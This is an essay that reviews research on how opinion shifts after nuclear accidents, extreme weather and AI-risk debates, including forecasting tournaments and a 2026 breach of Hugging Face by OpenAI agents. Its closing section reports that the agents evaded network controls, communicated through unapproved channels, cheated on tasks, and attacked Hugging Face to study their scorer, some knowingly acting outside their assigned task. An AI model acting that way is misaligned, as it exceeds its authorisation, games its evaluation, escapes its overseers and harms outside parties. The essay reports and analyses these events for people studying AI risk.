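Some supporters of nuclear power could still argue that a Soviet accident showed nothing about Western reactors. A quarter of Germans thought an average German reactor was as risky as the one at Chernobyl, and about 70 percent of Americans thought a similar accident could happen in the United States. Whether foreign reactors resemble one's own is therefore an important auxiliary belief. If a poorly run laboratory in another country loses control of an AI system, people will have to make a similar judgment about whether that laboratory resembles their own country's.

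A severe accident can also raise some perceptions of risk and lower others. McDaniels (1988), *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, draws on a survey of 22 graduate students in Pittsburgh that happened to take place a few weeks before the Chernobyl disaster. In late May, McDaniels put the same questions to 55 people, including 19 from the same graduate program. On seven-point scales, the students' average dread of nuclear power was 0.48 points higher in the second survey, but their rating of its severity, meaning how certain a mishap was to kill people, was 0.68 points lower. Few deaths had been confirmed by then, and the students may have expected such an accident to kill many more people at once.

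McDaniels wonders whether the Chernobyl accident had "simply reinforced existing attitudes", which would explain why the averages changed so little. If it had, fearful people would have become more fearful and calm people calmer, and the ratings would have spread out. Among the students, the spread was wider after the accident on six of the seven scales. But the students surveyed before and after were different people, with only about twenty in each group, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

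*Nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* covers more people, with 840 respondents from universities in Australia, England, France, West Germany and the Netherlands. Their reactions to the disaster were strongly related to their opinions on other nuclear issues. But they were surveyed only afterwards, so their old opinions may have shaped their reactions, or the disaster may have shaped both their reactions and their opinions.

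One survey measured opinions outside a laboratory before and after people watched a television documentary about safety at Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant in northwest England. *Nuclear waste* (1987) reports that 805 people in southwest England became more antinuclear on average. Some of them may have moved the other way, but the average gives no sign that the program mainly reinforced viewers' existing positions.

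### Who moved and who did not

After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose only briefly in West Germany, France, the United Kingdom and most of Scandinavia. Within a year, support was back to its old level or higher. In Spain and Italy, where many people had told pollsters they didn't know or had no settled view, opinion became more skeptical and stayed that way.

Renn suggests that committing to an opinion inoculates people against later bad news. Uncommitted people lack this protection and may use an accident as a reason to take a side. He saw a similar pattern after Chernobyl. Greece received less fallout than central Europe but had many uncommitted people, and opinion there changed dramatically.

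The evidence for this explanation comes from a handful of countries that differed in many other ways. Renn partly attributes Germany's recovery after 1979 to the crisis in Iran that year. He classes Spain as uncommitted in 1979 but as having settled opinions in 1986. The Spanish may well have made up their minds in between, but an explanation is hard to test if countries can change category between accidents. West Germany's large and lasting change after Chernobyl also shows that settled opinions can shift when fallout lands on people's own gardens.

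Activists probably behave differently from the public. Mazur reports that even Three Mile Island caused few supporters of nuclear power to change sides, and argues that people often take a position first and find their main reason for it later. When he interviewed thirty leaders of the antinuclear movement in 1973, the reason they gave most often was that nobody had proved the emergency cooling system would work in a full-sized reactor. That problem had been public for only about two years, and most of the leaders had been active for longer. Many people in the nuclear industry defended nuclear power as a way to depend less on Arab oil, although almost nobody had used that argument before the 1973 oil embargo.

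Mazur thinks the influence of friends and colleagues usually came first. Two-thirds of the thirty leaders had already been active in the environmental movement. He explains his own views the same way. As a young engineer at a missile company, he had no objection to building nuclear missiles, but by 1969, when he was a sociology professor on a campus that opposed them, he objected to building them.

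If he is right, an accident that refutes an activist's favorite argument may not change her position, because she can replace it with another. But a new reason doesn't make the earlier ones bad. A campaigner who had worried about radioactive waste for ten years might learn about a faulty cooling system that worried her more. She could then truthfully and reasonably name the cooling system as her main reason.

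In a survey of 1,965 Germans after Chernobyl, 43 percent thought television and radio had covered the accident fairly, 14 percent thought the coverage was too negative, and 12 percent thought it was too positive. Those who saw a bias were mostly strong supporters or opponents of nuclear power, which suggests that biased assimilation happens outside the laboratory and mainly among people with strong views.

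Most people have not yet held a view of AI risk for years. The nuclear record suggests that the first serious AI accidents may shape their views more than later ones, and that by the third or fourth, many will have a position to defend.

### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about blame

People can accept an unwelcome fact without changing their politics if they disagree about what the fact means or who is responsible for it. Brian Gaines and his colleagues observed this during the Iraq war and published their findings in 2007. Democrats and Republicans both took account of rising American casualties and of the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but they interpreted these facts differently. A supporter of the war could know roughly how many soldiers had died but consider the number small for a war, or accept that nobody had found the weapons but suppose that Iraq had moved them.

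The political scientist Martin Bisgaard found a similar pattern in economic crises. His 2015 article on Britain showed that, after the financial crash, supporters and opponents of the government came to agree that the economy was in serious trouble but disagreed about whether the government was to blame. In 2019 he reported experiments in the United States and Denmark in which people accepted news about the economy and then credited or blamed the government according to their party.

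People can disagree more sharply about blame as the facts become clearer. As long as a government's supporters can deny that there is a recession, they don't need to explain why it wasn't the government's fault.

Some of this may not be motivated reasoning. A severe recession has many causes, so someone who already thought the government competent has some reason to look for a cause other than the government.

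Trust may divide people in the same way. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates at a school near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power knew the facts about it equally well, but supporters had more trust in what government and industry officials told them and in their willingness to protect the public. So teaching opponents more about reactors probably would not have closed the gap.

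Among Germans surveyed after Chernobyl, almost a third trusted both pro-nuclear and antinuclear sources, about a quarter trusted only the antinuclear ones, a fifth trusted only the pro-nuclear ones, and 15 percent trusted neither. Renn thinks many people assumed that each side told part of the truth and left out whatever didn't suit it. That fairly describes how supporters and opponents behave in Plous's studies.

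Support for a policy can also change without a similar change in people's sense of their own risk. Only 15 percent of Germans were convinced that the Chernobyl fallout would harm their health, yet more than 70 percent wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy. Renn suggests that the many supporters of a ban or freeze who saw no threat to themselves were partly directing their anger over confusing official advice at nuclear power. They might also have worried about other people or the next accident. Whatever their reasons, a pollster who asked only about personal danger would have badly misjudged support for a ban.

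### Extreme weather and opinion on climate change

Nuclear accidents are rare, and most people only hear about them, whereas floods, heatwaves and hurricanes happen often and millions of people experience them directly. If events can bring political opponents closer to agreement, repeated personal experience should make that more likely.

*Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) is a review of research on how partisans respond to such events. It starts from two opposing predictions. A flood might make the risks so immediate that people care more about getting the answer right than about agreeing with their party. Or it might feel like a threat to the party's position, so that Democrats demand action more urgently and Republicans deny the connection to climate change more firmly.

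In the evidence reviewed, the gap between American partisans usually persists after extreme weather. It does not broadly narrow or widen, so neither prediction has done well.

Public attention to climate change rises after extreme weather but soon falls again. A 2023 study of 18 major hurricanes by Torricelli and colleagues found that talk of climate change on Twitter rose by 80 percent in the affected regions and then quickly died down. In 46 countries, searches about climate change rose slightly after unusual temperatures, but only for a few days. After hot spells in China, people searched for ways to cope with extreme weather but not for ways to limit climate change.

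What people notice depends partly on what they already believe. In rural Bangladesh, people who thought that droughts had become more common overestimated how many had occurred. Opponents who perceive an event similarly may still explain it differently. Democrats and other residents of Pittsburgh saw similar changes in flood risk, but Democrats were more likely to attribute the flooding to climate change. Zanocco and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018, when liberals and conservatives reported similar levels of harm from extreme weather but disagreed about how much climate change had worsened it. These results closely resemble Bisgaard's, except that people disagreed about the role of climate change rather than the role of the government.

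In a 2018 study by Josh Pasek, 72 percent of strong Republicans recognized that scientists believed humans were causing climate change, but only 36 percent believed it themselves. Similarly, publicizing what most AI experts think may correct people's beliefs about expert opinion without changing their own views.

A hurricane in North Carolina produced one of the clearest signs of opinion moving in both directions. Usry, Husser and Sparks reported in 2022 that Republicans directly affected by the storm moved closer to Democrats, on average, in how threatening they considered climate change, while the most politically engaged and strongly partisan Republicans became more skeptical. Averages can hide a committed minority like this, and the result fits the hardening view better than most of the survey experiments do. But Bayes and colleagues treat it as an exception to the more common pattern,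 in which gaps stay the same.

Partisan gaps can also appear around a danger that had not previously divided people. Long, Chen and Rohla used phone location data to show that residents of Republican-leaning precincts in Florida were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely than those in Democratic-leaning ones to follow an evacuation advisory for a hurricane in 2017. There had been no such gap for earlier hurricanes, and the most likely explanation is that the politics surrounding hurricanes had changed.

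Several studies find that people who say extreme weather has harmed them, including conservatives, are more supportive of climate policy. But this link mostly disappears when researchers use objective measures, such as how close someone lived to the event or how much damage it did there. Perhaps harm changes people's minds only when they feel harmed. Alternatively, people who already worry about climate change may be more likely to say that a storm harmed them. Bayes and colleagues recommend following the same people over time, which would help separate these explanations.

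Policies that don't require agreement about causes seem easier to support. Someone who wants a higher flood wall only has to believe that her town will flood again. To support cuts in emissions on the same grounds, she also has to believe that emissions make floods worse. The review cites some evidence that local protection wins support more easily than global limits, especially among people with weak prior beliefs and when nobody attributes the weather to climate change.

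The AI dispute divides in the same way. After an agent escapes from a test, treaty advocates and people who fear a global regime might readily agree that companies should isolate their test systems better. Supporting a treaty in response also requires believing that competition between countries made the escape more likely, or that only international limits can prevent the next one.

### Mild events, severe events and the remedy

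The nuclear cases suggest that the two camps will find it easier to read a mild AI incident in opposite ways than a severe one. When a breakdown is contained, one camp can cite the breakdown and the other can cite the containment. After a disaster there is no containment to cite, and the British polls of 1986 show that many supporters of a technology will then stop supporting it within weeks.

American opinion shifted far more after the mild accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania than after the catastrophic one at Chernobyl in Ukraine. Net support for building new plants fell by 25 points after Three Mile Island, whereas opposition to nuclear power rose by only about 5 points after Chernobyl. The two figures measure different things, and opposition was already higher by 1986, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that distance matters as well as severity. A severe AI accident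 at a foreign company might move opinion less than a smaller one at a familiar company nearby.

Public policy can also change while much of the disagreement remains. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the 1979 accident as a precedent because it led to major efforts to regulate nuclear power even though, by most estimates, it did relatively minor damage. Large majorities, including many people who still wanted new plants, already wanted stricter safety standards, so those efforts did not depend on turning the industry's supporters against nuclear power.

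A severe AI incident might shift the argument between the camps from how dangerous AI is to who is to blame. Treaty advocates would blame the race between countries. Those who expect AI to behave like earlier technologies would blame the operator's poor security, and those concerned with present harms would blame a company that nobody had held to account. People who fear a global regime could accept that AI was more dangerous than they had thought and still fear the regime as much as before.

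## How experts, forecasters and audiences change their views on AI risk

The surveys after nuclear accidents mostly covered the general public, and the polarization experiments mostly used students and online volunteers. A few studies now follow people more like the leaders of the governance camps, or compare their arguments. These studies test more directly whether people who argue about AI risk behave like the partisans in the experiments.

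### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes as having four stages of deliberation. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. It recruited specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting world events. Participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments as well as to forecast accurately.

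The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

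Some readers doubted this was a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another thought discussion had declined over time. If they were right, more time and better-informed opponents might have produced agreement.

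### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a second attempt, in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers expected each of these 11 to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

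The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds. Participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. Each had to summarize the other's position and then suggest cruxes, meaning questions whose answers could change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, and generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

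The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Forecast | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
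| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two sides moved closer together rather than polarizing. The gap between their median forecasts narrowed from about 25 percentage points to about 20, and the ratio of their odds fell from 333 to 208. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, although they had spent weeks reading objections to their view, which should have strengthened their beliefs if the hardening view were right. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

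The arguments don't seem to have caused much of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said they now expected a better policy response. One, who went from 60 to 30 percent, was partly reacting to the shift in public opinion. Only one of the six cited a point about the risk itself, which was a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose.

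The results don't clearly show parallel updating either. Both groups became slightly less worried on average, as Coppock might expect if they had seen the same news, but their median forecasts moved towards each other. Each group had only 11 people, so one or two forecasts can determine which pattern appears. The project also had no comparison group of people who followed the news in those months without taking part, and the organizers had looked for participants who would collaborate well. In other sciences, where such projects usually end in a joint experiment, about a third of the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported that someone's beliefs had shifted.

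### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the two sides might still disagree. One was that they hadn't understood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because by the end each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did. For instance, concerned participants knew that skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples.

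A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed, however, that when the skeptics summarized the concerned group's position, they left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The skeptics' own list began with the claim that many things must go wrong for humanity to go extinct. Herd found the same two framings in Carlsmith and Soares, so the skeptics may have understood the concerned group's individual arguments better than the framing that connected them.

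The sides also expected different things to happen by 2030, but these differences explained little of their disagreement about 2100.

The two groups' expectations about the more distant future explained more of their disagreement. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The median answer was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent in the skeptical group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

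These dates can work as auxiliary beliefs. An agent that escapes from a test in 2026 is an urgent warning to someone who expects humans to lose their dominant position within twenty years. Someone who expects that to take four centuries can accept the same facts and see only a fault that engineers have plenty of time to fix.

The two sides also disagreed about how quickly the world changes. Skeptics started from the observation that change is usually slow, while the concerned group started from the observation that extinctions often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that skeptics generally thought society was more resilient than the concerned group did.

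Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader of the institute's summary suggested that their position forced them to do this, because anyone predicting an unprecedented disaster needs a theory of why the future will differ from the past, while people who predict no disaster can point to history. A third reader accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

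### How to value a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each participant's estimates implied if the event didn't happen.

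A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's mind as well as able to do so. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will go up to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 15.7. Rosenberg and colleagues measure how much she can expect to learn from the answer, which they call its value of information. Their figures for this example match a standard formula from information theory:

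$$V = H(p) - \left[c\,H(p_1) + (1-c)\,H(p_0)\right]$$

$$H(p) = -p\log_{10}p - (1-p)\log_{10}(1-p)$$

- *H* measures uncertainty. It is zero when she is sure of the answer and highest at 50 percent.
- *p* is her present estimate of the chance of catastrophe, here 0.20.
- *c* is the chance she gives the crux event, here 0.35.
- *p*₁ and *p*₀ are what she will believe if the event does or doesn't happen, here 0.28 and 0.157.

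Her uncertainty is 0.2173 now and will average 0.2128 once she knows the answer, so the crux is worth the difference, 0.0045. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173, so the crux is worth about 2 percent of the oracle's value. That would put it among the concerned group's best cruxes. For each participant's most valuable question, the researchers found a median value of 5.3 percent of the oracle's in the concerned group and 9.5 percent among the skeptics.

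The researchers used a separate measure, the value of discrimination, for how much the answer to a question should reduce disagreement between two people. In their example of an almost perfect crux, one person puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and another at 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives that growth a 1 percent chance and the second 44 percent. Once they know in 2030 whether the growth happened, they should nearly agree on the chance of extinction.

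The real participants seldom disagreed in this way. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

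Part of the reason is that, under the averaging rule Dorst discusses, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently believe there is more than a 10 percent chance that her estimate will rise above 1 percent. The institute also points out that if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Rosenberg and colleagues add that 2030 is early in a period that runs to 2100, and that they may have missed better questions.

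Measuring changes in percentage points also makes the skeptics look more stubborn than they were. If METR did find these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. That would narrow the gap between the two groups by less than one percentage point, but it is a tenfold increase, and it would cut the ratio of the groups' odds from 333 to about 33.

### What would change each side's mind

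The table gives group medians for six of the questions. The figures in a row may come from different people, so they don't always combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens, if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25%, 22.8% | 1% | 1%, 0.1% |
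| Most of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6%, 32.4% | 3% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28%, 16.7% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 5% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40%, 18.9% | 2% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two events | 5% | 17%, 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3%, 0.1% |

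The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether researchers could solve alignment, while the skeptics wanted evidence of AI seeking power or of technology capable of killing everyone. A theoretical solution to alignment would reassure the concerned group more than anything else in the table, but it would not change the views of the skeptics, who had never been very worried about the theory. Research that answers one side's main question may therefore do little to persuade the other.

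For both skeptics and the concerned group, the best crux that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics cared whether superforecasters did, and not at all whether alignment researchers did. The concerned group cared most about alignment researchers and somewhat about superforecasters. Kahan would probably say that participants were matching their views to their group's. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

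A crux like this is also less useful than its score suggests. It scores well because a respected peer might respond to almost any important evidence, but it doesn't identify that evidence. If every superforecaster waited for the others to change their views first, none of them would change.

The forecasts allow a rough test of whether reasonable background beliefs would make the two groups disagree more. On 19 of the 37 questions, both groups' medians would move in the same direction if the event happened, compared with if it didn't. On 13, at least one group's median wouldn't move. The medians would move in opposite directions, as Eva and Finn did, on only five. The sample is small and most of these forecasts took about ten minutes, but they suggest that opposite interpretations of the same event are uncommon even among people who disagree this much.

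One of the five exceptions concerns fatal incidents. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median skeptic expected to become more worried if AIs killed growing numbers of people in two separate events, while the median concerned participant expected to become less worried, which would bring their views closer. Perhaps the concerned group thought such disasters would frighten governments into acting in time. But when participants spent only ten minutes on a similar question, the concerned group's median rose to 37 percent, so the result may not mean much.

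Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried person might imagine a system that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a trivial case that only technically meets the definition. Both might stand by their predictions when the event occurs and still disagree about whether it was the event they had in mind.

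### Whether the evidence has arrived

For the question about dangerous abilities to resolve yes, METR or a similar group would have to conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". The Hugging Face breach does not settle this by itself, because an agent that escapes a test and breaks into a company may still be unable to support itself or survive attempts to stop it. It is unclear whether any evaluator has drawn all three conclusions about one system.

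It is also unclear how the 22 participants would answer today. Their forecasts date from spring 2023, and only asking the same people again would show whether their views have changed as they predicted. Lilley and Wheaton's participants were less open to real facts than to imagined ones, and if AI forecasters are similar, even the expected 5 percent is an overestimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks their forecasts of nearer events, using 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more.

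| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Forecasters' accuracy was also unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was. These wider results don't support the conclusion, which a treaty advocate might draw, that the skeptics have been proved wrong.

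Faster progress than expected should at least make both sides expect powerful AI sooner, but it may not be a reason for them to be more afraid. One of the 37 questions in the collaboration asked about AI solving new mathematical problems. The median skeptic's estimate of the danger was 0.12 percent if this happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't, and the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried if it happened. Skeptics who were badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad can consistently keep their view of the danger, because they had already said that this sort of success would be little evidence of it.

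### Where public arguments part ways

The adversarial collaboration took months of work by 22 people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) look for the sources of disagreement in arguments people have already made in public. They use 493 long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, dating from 2018 to March 2026.

Language models first summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and supporting premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed.

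The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82 percent of the pairs as real contradictions and searched for the premises on which the two sides clashed. A clash counted as a root if it would remain even after the other clashes were resolved.

People can disagree often about facts simply because they mention many facts. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each premise type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises.

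| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

In one pair, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that the industry can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether other, well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a failure.

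If opponents mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, a fuller account of an incident won't resolve much of their disagreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy could accept the same report of an AI escape and draw different lessons because they disagree about whether people could recover from a worse failure. This fits the view that people with different background beliefs can reasonably draw opposite conclusions. It also resembles Bisgaard's finding that voters who agreed about a recession still disagreed about its cause.

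The speakers often didn't state these background beliefs. They left about a third of their causal premises unsaid, compared with fewer than a tenth of their factual ones. After an incident, people may therefore argue about what the agent did without mentioning the belief behind their disagreement.

Koçak and colleagues say that opponents rarely disagree about current facts, but nearly a fifth of the root clashes were factual, more than were about values. The types can also be hard to tell apart. In the example above, the models classed the question of whether past countermeasures are a good guide to disasters that allow no second chance as "factual", though it looks at least as much like a question about causes. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests that the summaries are reliable but doesn't show whether the clashes were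 classified correctly.

The finding about values applies mainly to how dangerous AI is. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support, but its main question asked for the probability of a catastrophe, which depends little on values. Values can matter more in questions of policy. When the researchers compared the views of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and investor Ray Dalio on jobs, both men expected AI to eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements were about values. One was whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to protect those it harms. Treaty advocates and people who fear a global regime may also be divided partly by values.

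The podcast analysis can't show whether anyone changed their mind. It compares what different guests said, sometimes years apart, and most of them never debated each other. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts may later turn into conflicts of identity, but they did not measure whether this happens.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how individuals' views changed. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is one of the five alignment researchers whose opinions served as a crux in the adversarial collaboration. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments,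 and then the audience asked questions.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

The average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. The 20-point jump in the median overstates the typical change because the wide answer ranges hide small changes and can turn a modest shift into a large one.

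| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Became more worried | Became less worried | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as expected if people average new arguments with what they already know. This also fits Renn's suggestion that committing to an opinion protects people against later bad news. The experts moved in the opposite direction from everyone else, but "20 percent" of ten experts is two people, so chance could easily explain the difference. Even a real difference would not be polarization between opposing camps, because experts and newcomers gave similar estimates before the talk.

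People's initial estimates did not significantly predict who would change. If unwelcome arguments usually backfired, people with low initial estimates should have become less worried and the others more worried. However, few committed opponents probably chose to attend a talk about a book with that title. Even before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

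The study also had no control group. People may have given the answer that Soares, one of the study's two authors, had just argued for, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if unimpressed listeners were more likely to skip the second, the results would exaggerate the effect. The evening mainly presented one side, so the study was more a test of whether people respond to persuasion than of how they divide over mixed evidence.

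Participants' average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares say that confidence rose even among people whose estimates had not changed. Asking only about the probability of extinction would not have revealed this slight increase.

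## How the camps read the 2026 Hugging Face breach

Four months after Soares spoke at Harvard, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and every camp had to explain the same event. The published reactions show that people disagreed about what had gone wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone's view of AI changed, which is what the three views' predictions are about.

### What happened

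In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents evaded controls meant to keep them off the internet, worked together through channels OpenAI had not approved, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. No human told them to do this. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release.

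OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon found one, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but took part anyway.

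*On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The breach therefore did not demonstrate the dangerous abilities that forecasters had used as a crux.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the company admitted responsibility on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

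It is unclear whether anyone stopped the attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the agents achieved all their goals and went back to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, but don't know why those runs ended. In Plous's studies, by contrast, supporters of a technology could point to safeguards that had worked.

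It is also unclear how much OpenAI's staff knew at the time. The independent investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its response. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) considers both essential to understanding the attack. There is therefore much better outside evidence about the agents' actions than about the human actions that matter most to anyone who blames people for the breach.

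### Four readings of the breach

The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compares the breach to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. But some of the disagreement about the breach is over facts that investigators could check, whereas an inkblot has no right answer.

Many people who already worried about AI took the breach as a warning about loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She thought future groups of agents could hide their tracks better, so there might not be another warning this clear. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still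 didn't know how to prevent one. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the breach the clearest warning shot so far.

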